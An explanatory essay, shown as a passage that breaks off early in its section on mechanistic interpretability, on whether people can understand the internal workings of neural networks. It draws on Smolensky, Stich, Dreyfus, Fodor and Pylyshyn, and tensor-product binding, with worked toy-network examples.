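# Can people understand the internal operations of subsymbolic AI systems?

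## Symbolic and subsymbolic systems, and what it means to understand one

Subsymbolic AI systems are computer programs that work by doing arithmetic on large arrays of learned numbers. Artificial neural networks are the main example today, and chatbots, image recognition and machine translation run on them. Symbolic systems, the older kind, work on tokens such as words or logical terms, following rules that a programmer wrote and another person can read. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in a neural network. The engineers who ran the procedure can print every number and still not know why the system gave a particular answer.

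Philosophers, cognitive scientists and engineers have argued since the 1980s over whether people can understand what happens inside subsymbolic systems. Some hold that the processing has no accurate translation into human concepts. Others think that trained networks contain mechanisms a patient researcher can find and interpret, or that the systems can describe their own processing in words. Some would rather build systems to be legible from the start, and others think complete understanding was never a sensible goal. The dispute is about both how the systems work and what "understand" means.

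### Symbols and rules

Newell and Simon gave the classic statement of the symbolic approach in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. They define a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns that combine into larger structures called expressions. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. Newell and Simon conjectured that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action", and they made clear that this could turn out to be false.

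They also remarked that "neither machines nor programs are black boxes", since people designed them and can open them up. If a theorem prover gets lost among too many possible proofs, for example, someone can find the flaw by reading the program in light of a few runs, without building a hundred copies and collecting statistics to establish the failure.

A very small program shows what this kind of reading is like. The rule comes from Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, an analysis of what makes networks hard to understand. Every object is either red or blue, and either a box or a cylinder. Red cylinders and blue boxes get the label 1, and everything else gets 0. As nested if-statements:

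```
if the object is red:
    if it is a cylinder: label 1
    otherwise:           label 0
otherwise:
    if it is a cylinder: label 0
    otherwise:           label 1
```

Given a red box, the program takes the first branch because the object is red, then assigns the label 0 because it is not a cylinder. This trace explains the label in the words a person would use to describe the task, and anyone who wants red boxes to get the label 1 can see which line to edit.

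### Units, weights and layers

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic idea of a neural network has not changed since the 1940s and 1950s. A network consists of simple units, or neurons, joined by connections that each have a strength, called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, usually adds its own constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Søgaard compares such functions to a simple tax system with one rule below a threshold and another above it.

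Units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds numbers that encode the input, and the output layer holds the answer. The layers between them are "hidden", meaning that nobody specifies what their activations should be. The activations of a layer form a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The weights serve the same purpose as program text in a symbolic system.

A network learns by adjusting its weights, which usually start at random values. The training procedure runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works out in which direction a small change to each weight would reduce the error. It makes all those small changes, then repeats the process with more examples. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, explained that the procedure should change a very large number of weights very slightly, so that a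 new item does not wipe out what the network has already stored. The changes add up for the new item but mostly cancel for unrelated items.

Hinton and colleagues also gave the standard account of how such a network codes what it stores. In a local representation each entity has its own unit, while in a distributed representation a pattern of activity over many units stands for each entity, and each unit helps code many entities. They preferred distributed representations for the practical reason that a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also change its predictions about gorillas, with no extra machinery, if its patterns for the two animals are similar. The drawback is that no particular place holds the memory of a particular item. They also warned that when a network's behavior depends on the entire pattern of interacting influences, the understanding people believe they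 have from wiring it up by hand "can often be illusory".

Large language models, the systems behind current chatbots, are very large networks of this kind. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how they work. Software first cuts text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words; a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model turns each token into a vector. A long series of layers then modifies these vectors, using an operation called attention to bring in information from earlier in the text, so that the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came before. The last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in very large bodies of text. They then train it to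 follow instructions, to give answers that human raters prefer and, in "reasoning" models, to write out intermediate steps before answering. According to Griffiths and colleagues, modern networks have millions, billions or trillions of weights, and the training text of large language models contains trillions of tokens.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) makes the contrast with symbols easy to see by printing the same sentence as a syntax tree, with words at the tips of its branches, and as a vector of about fifty decimals that begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763.

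### One rule, two networks

More than one network can also implement the rule about boxes and cylinders. Let x1 be 1 if the object is red and 0 if it is blue, and let x2 be 1 if it is a box and 0 if it is a cylinder. The label should then be 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function called exclusive or.

Some hidden units are necessary. Without them, the output would be a plain weighted sum, w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. The outputs for the red cylinder and the blue box would then add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so would the outputs for the other two objects. The rule requires totals of 2 and 0, so no choice of weights will work.

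With two hidden units there are several solutions. Here is one, which may be called the counting network:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

And here is another, the detector network:

y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The table gives the activations of the hidden units and the output of each network for all four objects.

| Object | x1, x2 | Counting network: hidden units | Output | Detector network: hidden units | Output |
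|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cylinder | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Red cylinder | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Blue box | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Red box | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks give the correct answer for every object, but they compute it differently. The counting network adds up how many of the two properties, red and box, the object has, and cancels the result if it has both. It does not distinguish a red cylinder from a blue box, since both produce the hidden vector (1, 0). The detector network has one unit that is active only for red cylinders and another that is active only for blue boxes. In the terms of Hinton and colleagues, the detector network uses a local code for these two cases, whereas the counting network is a small example of a distributed code. Its code for a red box involves both units, and one of those units is also active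 for two other objects.

No single number in either network represents the rule. The most likely candidate in the counting network is the −2, which seems to encode the exception for red boxes, but it does so only in combination with the other numbers. If the bias of the second hidden unit changes from −1 to 0 and the −2 stays the same, the output becomes minus the number of properties present, which is unrelated to the rule. The detector network contains only ones, minus ones and zeros, and a 1 taken from it could belong to any network. An activation is somewhat more informative, since a 1 on the first hidden unit of the detector network means "red cylinder". That covers only half of the rule, though, and a reader has to trace the weights to discover it.

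Each of these networks has eight numbers, counting the zero biases of the hidden units, and a reader can work through them in a few minutes. The inputs also have names, which helps. A network that classifies photographs instead starts from the brightness of many thousands of pixels, and no one has labelled any of its hidden units "red" or "box".

The neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure and representations it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. The counting and detector networks solve the same problem by different procedures. Keller and Eisenmann use Marr's levels to show what is odd about large language models. Engineers know the hardware well. They also know the software, which specifies a series of matrix multiplications, and they chose the training objective.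 But they fail to predict many of the models' abilities and behaviours, because training has tuned billions of weights and the procedure those weights implement isn't written down anywhere.

Griffiths and colleagues think the levels can also settle much of the long-running dispute between symbolic and neural network approaches, at least in the study of the human mind. They propose that symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problem, and subsymbolic processes describe how minds and networks approximately solve it. In the example, "exactly one of red and box" is a true and useful description of both networks, but someone who knows only that rule can't tell which network is running.

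### Smolensky's two processors

In the 1980s, researchers took up neural networks as models of the human mind, under the name connectionism. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) tried to explain what kind of description of the mind these models offer. He called the approach the subsymbolic paradigm and began by dividing mental work between two processors.

The conscious rule interpreter follows instructions one at a time, and these instructions can be put into words. A physics student uses it when starting from "energy is conserved" and deriving a result step by step. Knowledge in this form is good for a culture because many people have access to it, they can check one another's conclusions, and beginners can apply it with little experience. A conventional computer in effect follows such instructions very fast, and Smolensky thinks this explains why symbolic programs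 make decent models of novices.

The intuitive processor does nearly everything else, including perception, practised movement, fluent speech and the hunches of experts. As people acquire a skill, the intuitive processor gradually takes over from the rule interpreter. Symbolic AI had assumed that the intuitive processor also follows rules, only unconsciously, and that those rules use the same concepts people use when they think about the task aloud. Smolensky rejected this assumption. He wrote that systems built on it had turned out brittle, that writing out common sense as rules seemed impractical, and that researchers had learned almost nothing from it about how the brain represents knowledge. He gave these as the reasons connectionists had lost patience with the assumption, and did not claim to have refuted it. He thought substantial testing of the alternative was probably at least a decade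 away.

What, then, do the numbers in the intuitive processor stand for? The simplest answer would give each unit the meaning of a word. Smolensky considered that answer and turned it down, because units with such simple interactions could not handle a task like answering questions if each stood for a whole concept. On his account a conscious concept corresponds to a complex pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. A single unit stands for something finer than the concept, and he therefore placed the variables of the intuitive processor at a "subconceptual" level. His illustration was a 1986 model by Rumelhart and McClelland that produces the past tense of English verbs. A person describing the task would talk about the words "go" and "went". The model has instead a large number of fine phonetic features, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness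 and followed by backness", and its representation of "go" is a large pattern over these. (He went on to the stronger thesis that complete and exact accounts of the intuitive processor exist only at this lower level.)

The box-and-cylinder networks are thus only partly subsymbolic in his sense, since their inputs are ordinary concepts. In the counting network, the hidden unit that outputs 2 for a red box and 1 for a red cylinder or a blue box is closer to what he meant. We can describe its output as how many of the properties "red" and "box" an object has, but nobody sorting blocks would think of that as a concept of the task.

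Smolensky suggested that the two processors could share the same machinery. A network with enough skill in language could store a rule such as "if this condition holds, do that" as a pattern of activity, retrieve it when the condition arises, and carry out the action it describes. The intuitive processor would then follow rules by using words. No one could build such a network in 1988. Present-day reasoning models, which write intermediate steps in words before they answer, look much like it, though the resemblance does not establish that the written steps produce the answer.

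Patterns across subconceptual units can also have symbolic structure. McCoy and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, tested whether trained networks develop such structure unprompted. A plain sum of word vectors is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so they hypothesised that a network in effect multiplies each element's vector by a vector for its position (cats with subject, dogs with object) and adds up the results. They wrote this scheme as an equation, fitted it to a network's vectors, and fed the equation's vectors to the rest of the network in place of its own. The network's behaviour changed little, both for small networks that manipulate lists and for seven large language models. They could also edit a representation so that "clever" moved from the doctor to the lawyer in "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if it had read the altered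 sentence.

The result is strong evidence that a vector can carry symbolic structure that no one would guess from its numbers. It comes from tasks that people already describe symbolically, such as arithmetic, logic, code and sentence structure, so it is weaker evidence about the hunches and perceptions that Smolensky assigned to the intuitive processor. It also covers only how networks encode their inputs, which is one part of how they process them.

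### Grades of understanding, and who needs them

"Understanding a network" can mean being able to predict its outputs, being able to explain why an output occurred, or knowing what to change inside it to get a different output. The two networks show that a person can understand a network in one of these senses without understanding it in another.

Someone who has memorised the four labels can predict either network's output perfectly on the four objects without having looked inside, but could not say which network is in use or predict its output for a new object. Suppose the inputs may take values between 0 and 1, and a purple block with well-rounded edges comes in as x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.5. The counting network outputs 1 and the detector network outputs 0, which only someone who knows the procedure could have predicted. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies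 this test to explanations in general. It argues that people usually want to know what a system would do beyond the cases they have observed, so a true account of how it computes may still explain little if it doesn't help them predict that.

Explaining an output means answering a why-question. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds that a good answer compresses what people have observed by exploiting regularities in it, so a printout of the arithmetic does not qualify. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction for researchers who study the insides of networks and want to know which structures and features cause a prediction, as well as the prediction itself. For the blue box, "this unit detects blue boxes, and it was active" explains the detector network's output but would be false of the counting network, which has no such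 unit.

Suppose that blue boxes should no longer get the label 1, while everything else stays the same. The if-statements need an edit to the last line. The detector network needs one change, to the output weight of the blue-box unit, from 1 to 0. In the counting network, changing a single number is not enough, because the hidden units respond identically to blue boxes and red cylinders. The weight from x2 to the first hidden unit has to become 0, and the −2 has to become −1. Someone who knew only the rule that the network follows could not have worked out these changes.

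Developers can also change a network's behaviour without such knowledge, and routinely do, by training it again on new examples. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that developers need to design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the resulting mechanisms. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as more precise control or better design. Successful retraining does not meet this definition, and neither does an explanation that feels satisfying but does not help anyone predict or repair the network's behaviour.

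That definition mostly suits designers, who have to find and repair faults and so need to know how the network behaves over a whole range of inputs and which part to alter. A user, such as a doctor with a scan and a suggested diagnosis or an applicant whom a bank's system has turned down, has one output and must decide whether to rely on it or contest it. It helps users to know what the output depended on and whether their case resembles the ones on which the system does well. Søgaard mentions that opacity can deprive users of full agency and obscure what developers are responsible for. But he defines the relevant kind of opacity in terms of experts. A network is opaque in this sense when expert humans cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. Experts could therefore be able to explain a network that remains incomprehensible to everyone who has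 to act on its outputs. A user can also have good grounds to trust an output from a system that no expert could repair by hand.

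## The view that subsymbolic processing cannot be put into human concepts

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that the concepts people use for a task do not fit what a network does when it performs the task, so even a reader with unlimited patience could not translate one into the other without loss. This obstacle is different from size. A network with a trillion weights would be hard to understand, as would a program of a trillion lines even if every line were clear, but more time or a good summary would help. Most of them wrote between 1986 and 1990 about networks with a few dozen or a few hundred units, so size cannot explain the difficulties they described.

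### Concepts as approximations

Smolensky stated the claim as a hypothesis about the intuitive processor, which handles perception, fluent speech and expert hunches. He wrote that complete, formal and precise descriptions of this processor are "generally tractable not at the conceptual level, but only at the subconceptual level". He accepted that people can describe it in ordinary concepts if the description is incomplete (covering only some aspects of the processing), informal (putting complex behaviour in loose qualitative terms) or imprecise (holding only under idealised conditions).

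His reason is that a network's equations describe how units affect one another, while a concept is a pattern over many units. An analyst has to work out how the patterns affect one another, and can usually do so only approximately. Purely linear networks, in which every activation is a weighted sum, are an exception, because their patterns provably follow laws of the same form as their units do. This doesn't generally hold once a network uses functions such as ReLU. In the counting network for boxes and cylinders, "red" alone leaves the second hidden unit at 0, and so does "box" alone, but the two together switch it on, so the effect of a red box is not the sum of the effects of "red" and "box".

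A network's representation of a concept also changes with context. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had suggested finding a network's representation of coffee by taking the pattern for a cup with coffee and subtracting the pattern for a cup without it. Smolensky tried this on an imagined set of features. This left features that describe coffee in a cup, namely a hot brown liquid with a burnt smell, a flat top and curved sides, touching porcelain. Starting from a can with coffee, or a man with coffee, would leave a different pattern. The patterns overlap enough for the network to treat them alike in many ways, but none of them is "coffee" in every context, and a feature such as "brown liquid touching porcelain" belongs to neither the coffee nor the cup alone. In a symbolic program, by contrast, the token for coffee is the same wherever it occurs.

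Smolensky and Mary Riley built a network that shows how far an approximate description can be trusted. It answers questions about one simple electric circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistance increases. Some of its units represent features of the circuit, and others represent physically possible combinations of those features. No rule in the network states Ohm's law, because many units each hold a small piece of it. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network always settles on the right answer, and it fixes the parts of the answer in nearly the same order as a program that reasons step by step from rules. Under those conditions, describing the network as applying Ohm's law correctly predicts every answer.

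If the question contains contradictory information, that description stops working. A rule-based program might then deduce anything, whereas the network settles on a state that satisfies as many of the circuit laws as possible, even if that state violates Ohm's law. Only the equations for the units predict which state that will be. Smolensky compared the first description to classical mechanics and the equations to quantum mechanics. The designers put the knowledge into this network by hand, so it shows what an approximate description would look like but not how good the approximations are for networks that learn.

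One of the commentaries that the journal printed with Smolensky's article objected to the word "tractable" in his hypothesis. If the equations are exact and someone has fixed which patterns count as which concepts, anyone with enough computing time could calculate the behaviour in terms of concepts as precisely as they like. According to this commentary, the obstacle would then be the amount of computation, which Smolensky had treated as a limit in principle.

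The objection is right that people can get predictions in conceptual terms by running the network and labelling the results, but this doesn't give them a rule whose inputs and outputs are both concepts. If two patterns both count as "coffee" and the network goes on to treat them differently, there is no exact rule about coffee unless someone subdivides "coffee" until it is no longer the ordinary concept. Exact laws about units therefore differ in kind from approximate laws about concepts. But how good the approximation is depends on how often patterns with the same label behave differently, which researchers would have to measure for each network.

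Smolensky still expected networks to be explained, much as physics explains the laws of heat by the motion of molecules. He thought the science of language should consist of laws stated in words as far as possible. His example of subconceptual features, the phonetic features in the past-tense model, came from existing analyses of language. A phonetician can understand "roundedness preceded by frontalness", even though ordinary speakers have no word for it. His thesis is therefore about the everyday concepts people use for a task, and it leaves open whether a specialist could learn better ones.

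### Caloric, planets and the butler's pantry

Stich's *From connectionism to eliminativism*, another commentary on Smolensky's article, argues that concepts that describe a network only approximately may not describe anything that is really in it. For decades, for example, physicists explained heat by caloric, a supposed fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. The theory was successful, and Sadi Carnot used it in his work on the second law of thermodynamics. Then the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, gave better predictions over a wider range. Physicists concluded that caloric did not exist, although the laws about its flow had been roughly right.

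A theory can fail even though the things it describes exist, as Ptolemy's theory of the planets did. Stich admitted that philosophers have no agreed test for telling such cases from cases like caloric, and he called his own verdict a judgment call. He judged mental symbols to be more like caloric because of how beliefs change. A symbolic model adds a negation sign to a particular stored expression when someone stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante, and it adds new expressions containing a new symbol when someone learns about echidnas. In a network, either change means adjusting weights throughout the network, and generally no stable group of units or weights held the old belief and now holds the new one. Stich concluded that wherever networks predict people's behaviour better than symbolic models do, mental symbols do not exist.

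For human minds, that conclusion depends on a highly uncertain condition, as Stich himself said. For an AI system, half of the condition is already met, because chatbots run on neural networks. It is still an open question whether anything in the network corresponds to the symbols. On Stich's view, "the model believes that Paris is in France" would be false, as claims about caloric are, while on Smolensky's it would be a useful approximation. The only way to decide between the two views is to look in the network for counterparts to the symbols.

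John McCarthy, who championed logic as the basis for AI, was more willing to entertain the subsymbolic level than one might expect. McCarthy (1987), in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, a draft of his commentary on Smolensky, found it plausible enough to be worth exploring, along with the idea that some events at the symbolic level have subsymbolic causes. A new idea might make sense in symbols, for instance, while the explanation of how someone came to think of it does not. (His own research explored the opposite conjecture, that even creativeness can be programmed in symbols.)

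McCarthy objected to Smolensky's examples. One of the main ones was a network with forty units for features of rooms, such as having a ceiling or containing a toilet. Given that a room has a ceiling and an oven, the network infers that the room also has a coffee cup and no fireplace. It has no unit for "kitchen" or "bathroom". A typical bathroom is a combination of features that fit together well, and the network tends to settle into it from nearby combinations. Smolensky thought it was useful, but perhaps only metaphorical, to say that the network had a concept of a bathroom. McCarthy pointed out that every input to the network is a property of one room. A system has to represent relations between rooms to learn what a butler's pantry is, since that is the room between the kitchen and the dining room, or a closet, which might be a small windowless room that adjoins only a bedroom. As far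 as he could see, that would take an entirely different network.

People's idea of a bathroom is a loose cluster of typical features, so it's no surprise that the room network's version is hard to define exactly. A relation such as "between the kitchen and the dining room" is exact, but the network cannot represent such relations at all, so it provides no evidence about whether they would also turn into approximations.

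### Skill that experts cannot state as rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, reached a similar view by studying how people acquire skills. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they described a progression from novice to expert. Novices learn rules about features they can recognise without experience. A student driver learns to change gear at a certain speed, and a chess beginner learns to add up the values of the pieces. With practice, learners start to respond to cues no one has defined for them, such as the sound of an engine under strain. Experts see a situation as like others they have been in and respond as they did then. When asked for their rules, experts fall back on the ones they learned as beginners. The brothers thought this was why programs built from interviews with experts never reached expert performance.

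They also had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers that he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own. This is good evidence that strong chess doesn't need much conscious calculation, though the experiment involved only one player. It leaves open whether some set of rules would describe what Kaplan was doing without calculating. An outside investigator might discover such rules even if Kaplan couldn't report them, just as linguists have written down a good deal of the grammar that native speakers can't state.

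In their commentary on Smolensky, the brothers gave an argument that does not depend on what experts can report. They noted that anyone can give a hidden unit a meaning by collecting every input that produces a particular activation and saying that the unit at that activation represents this set. But the inputs in the set may have no simple feature in common. A unit would represent a feature in the ordinary sense only if part of the input determined its activation regardless of the rest. In the counting network, the first hidden unit has an activation of 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes. "Red cylinder or blue box" is a correct interpretation, but neither the colour nor the shape determines the activation by itself.

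So a unit can have a meaning that people can write down but would not recognise as a feature of the task. With thousands of inputs, that meaning might be just a long list. The argument proves only that this is possible. Experiments would have to show how often the units of trained networks are like this, and whether some other part of the network is easier to interpret.

### Many beliefs in one set of weights

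William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon turned the point about retraining into a longer argument in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They argue that it assumes beliefs are separate states, which people can gain or lose one at a time and which cause particular thoughts and actions. In their example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and took the morning train home. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train isn't running. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and folk psychology assumes that he may have used only one of them.

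Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Strings of ones and zeros encoded propositions such as "dogs have fur", and the network learned to give an output near 1 for the true ones and near 0 for the false ones. This network, A, learned sixteen propositions, and a second network, B, learned the same sixteen plus "fish have eggs". Each network stored everything it had learned in 68 connections. When the researchers compared the two networks, they found that the weights differed throughout. No part of B stored the extra proposition, and no part shared by both networks stored "dogs have fur". All the connections take part in every answer, so it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition caused a given output. They added that countless other networks could store "dogs have fur" without sharing any other feature that could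 be described in terms of units and weights. They concluded that if the mind works like this, it contains no beliefs as folk psychology understands them.

A network with only three weights can reproduce the effect. Its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3, where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". It starts with all its weights at ½ and answers "yes" to three questions. Then someone retrains it to answer "no" to the question about the hippie and keep its other answers.

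| Question | Code | Output with weights (½, ½, ½) | Output with weights (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do dogs have fur? | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Do cats have fur? | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Did the hippie touch the debutante? | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the weights (1, 0, 0) give the new set of answers. Changing one answer has changed all three weights, so none of the old weights was by itself the belief about the hippie.

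Still, the belief about the hippie can be separated from the others. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones gives (½, −½, −½). This change adds 0 to the answers about dogs and cats and −1 to the answer about the hippie, so it affects only one of the three beliefs. That belief corresponds to a direction in the space of possible weights, which someone who inspects the weights one by one would miss. But the direction depends on which other answers must stay the same, and three weights can store only three independent answers. The answer to a fourth question with the code (1, 1, 1) would fall from 1.5 to 1 as a side effect. The example therefore weakens the claim that nothing in the network corresponds to a single belief, but supports the claim that beliefs in shared weights are not independent in the way common sense assumes.

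The philosopher Andy Clark replied in *Connectionist Minds* (1990) that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had looked for beliefs at the wrong level. He recommended examining the patterns of activation that the weights produce. His main example was NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg had trained to pronounce English text. They averaged the activations of its hidden units for each letter-sound pair, then grouped the resulting patterns by similarity. Vowels formed one large group and consonants another, with similar sounds close together within each. Networks trained from different random starting weights ended with different weights but much the same groups. So networks can share a structure that comparing their weights would not reveal, and that structure can match a distinction people already draw.

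Ramsey, Stich and Garon had anticipated this kind of reply. They said that patterns of activation come and go, whereas people keep their beliefs while asleep. Defining a belief as a lasting disposition to produce a certain pattern would not make it a separate cause, because the disposition would still depend on all the weights at once.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Explaining an output requires knowing what was active while the network computed it, and Clark's approach is a promising way to find that out. But to stop a network from outputting one falsehood without changing anything else, a person needs to know how the weights store it, and the argument from shared weights gives serious reason to doubt that this is possible. The NETtalk result is also limited, because vowels and consonants are categories, and finding them isn't the same as finding a proposition such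 as "fish have eggs". Grouping patterns by similarity also doesn't show that the network uses the groups.

### The argument from lost constituents

Fodor and Pylyshyn, the leading defenders of symbols, shared Ramsey, Stich and Garon's view that networks lack the structure of thought, but they took this as a reason to reject networks as models of the mind. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* compares two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever "P and Q" appears, it writes P. The expression "A and B" literally contains "A", and the same operation works on any other pair, however complicated its members. The network has a node labelled "A and B" connected to a node labelled "A", so that activity in the first causes activity in the second. Neither node contains the other or has any meaningful parts.

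Fodor and Pylyshyn stressed that erasing or swapping the labels would not change how the network runs, whereas changing the symbols on the tape would change what the symbolic machine does. They were writing about human thought, but the warning also applies to attempts to explain an AI system by attaching words to its parts. A diagram with readable labels may be easy to follow and still leave out why the system behaves as it does.

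They also denied that a distributed representation supplies the missing parts. If the pattern for "cup" includes a feature for having a handle, that feature belongs to the definition of a cup. It isn't a part of "cup" in the way that "Mary" is a part of "John loves Mary". A set of features such as John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object can't reliably represent whole sentences either, because it doesn't record which features go together. The set for "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" is identical to the set for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would separate the two, but this would require roughly as many features as there are sentences.

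Fodor and Pylyshyn argued for symbols on the grounds that people's abilities come in related groups. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". If sentences had no parts, learning a language would be like memorising a phrase book, and a person could easily know one of these sentences without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could run a symbolic machine, just as a computer's circuits can. They saw no other way to get structured symbols out of a network, and said that if there was one, nobody had given any indication of how to do it.

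A more recent version of the argument, by Northeastern University researcher Walid Saba, is directly about explanation. In *No Generalization without Understanding and Explanation*, a post on the *Communications of the ACM* blog, he imagines two agents that work out 3 × (5 + 2). One has definitions of addition and multiplication, so it can explain each step and handle any other sum. The other has learned from examples and looks for a similar one it has seen before. Saba thinks neural networks are like the second agent. He holds that they break their inputs up into meaningless "microfeatures", after which "the original components are lost", so no one can ever explain the output in terms of those components. He proposes making networks one module among many, alongside others that reason in symbols.

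Much of the post is about what Saba thinks language models will never be able to do. He reports that GPT-4o and o1, both released in 2024, failed at a sliding-tile puzzle, and that the models tested misread a sentence in which "Barcelona" means a city, a football team and a voting population. Failures by a few models cannot prove that a whole architecture has a permanent limit, and language models have become much better at reasoning since then. Saba himself says that comparing a network to a table of stored examples is a simplification. The two networks for boxes and cylinders don't look anything up, and their steps can be explained.

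The claim about lost components doesn't depend on these examples, and it is more extreme than what the earlier critics said. Fodor and Pylyshyn regarded microfeatures as ordinary features with meanings, and objected only that they were not parts in the right sense. Saba's CACM post relies on the premise that distributing a representation destroys its parts beyond recovery. This is a mathematical claim, so a single counterexample would refute it.

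### Getting the parts back out of a vector

Smolensky published the counterexample in full in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures in Connectionist Systems* (1990). His scheme, which McCoy and colleagues later fitted to trained networks, uses one vector for each thing and another for its role. It records that John is the agent by multiplying every number in John's vector by every number in the vector for "agent" and arranging the results in a grid, called an outer product. It does the same for the other participants, then adds up the grids.

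To represent who loves whom in "John loves Mary", leaving out the verb, let John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), agent = (1, 1) and patient (the one who is loved) = (1, −1). The rows below come from the person's vector and the columns from the role's.

```
John × agent      Mary × patient      Sum
  1    1              0    0           1    1
  0    0              1   −1           1   −1
```

Multiplying both numbers in each row of the sum by ½ and adding the results gives the agent. The first row gives ½ + ½ = 1 and the second gives ½ − ½ = 0, so the agent is (1, 0), which is John. Multiplying the first number in each row by ½ and the second by −½ gives the patient. The rows then give 0 and 1, which is Mary. The method works because (½, ½) gives 1 when multiplied with the vector for "agent" and 0 with the vector for "patient", while (½, −½) does the reverse. "Mary loves John" uses the same four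 vectors but produces a different grid, with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1).

In this example, the top row still represents only John because his vector is (1, 0), but this separation isn't necessary. If John = (1, 1) and Mary = (1, −1), the sum has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). No number in it represents only John or only Mary, and a person looking at it would be unlikely to guess that it represents two people. Multiplying by (½, ½) still returns exactly (1, 1), and multiplying by (½, −½) still returns (1, −1).

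So a vector can preserve constituents, and the general claim that distributing them destroys them is false. The method also handles the sentence about John, Mary, Bill and Sally. Each clause gets its own grid, and multiplying the grids by different vectors for "first clause" and "second clause" keeps the loving separate from the hating, without a new feature for every sentence. But the array grows with each level of nesting, and exact recovery requires enough numbers to keep the roles independent. For example, a third role, "instrument", might have the vector (1, 0), which is half the sum of the vectors for "agent" and "patient". Recovering the agent would then return John plus half of the instrument.

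In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected that John's vector isn't present in the sum. They argued that the word "John" is on the page whenever "John loves Mary" is, but the vector for John appears only if someone carries out the multiplication, and something that isn't there can't cause anything. They were applying Fodor and Pylyshyn's earlier requirement that the structure of symbols must itself cause what the system does.

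The requirement is also reasonable for explanation. If an analyst can extract John from a vector but the network never uses him, the analyst has learned what information the vector contains but very little about why the network gave its answer. But a network can extract John itself, using only two units in the next layer that each take one row of the grid with weights of ½ and ½. Their activations are John's vector, and later layers can act on it. Whether John was "there" beforehand then matters less than whether changing his vector in the sum changes what the network does next.

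A person chose all the vectors, so the arithmetic doesn't show whether trained networks store constituents this way. A network could learn a messier code whose parts can't be recovered by any simple operation, or one that keeps only the parts it needed for its training task. The experiments by McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues are evidence that some networks come close to this scheme on tasks with an obvious symbolic structure.

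Even a perfect match would settle only part of the dispute. The method recovers which vector fills which role, but it assumes that "John" is the same vector every time. If the vector for coffee changes between the cup and the can, as Smolensky expected, an analyst looking for what the agent spilled will recover the vector for coffee in a cup, not coffee in general. The analyst could then read the sentence's structure exactly, but its contents would still fit human concepts only approximately.

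## The view that trained networks contain mechanisms people can read

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they affect one another. Researchers in the field think that training produces organised mechanisms, which an investigator can recover much as a biologist works out what happens inside a cell. They agree with critics that nobody wrote the weights, that a single unit often has no clear meaning, and that the same weights store everything the network has learned, but they deny that these facts make the mechanisms impossible to recover.

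### Three claims and a forecast

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, set out the programme after a long study of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They made three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which may be a single neuron or a weighted combination of several, and people can understand it.
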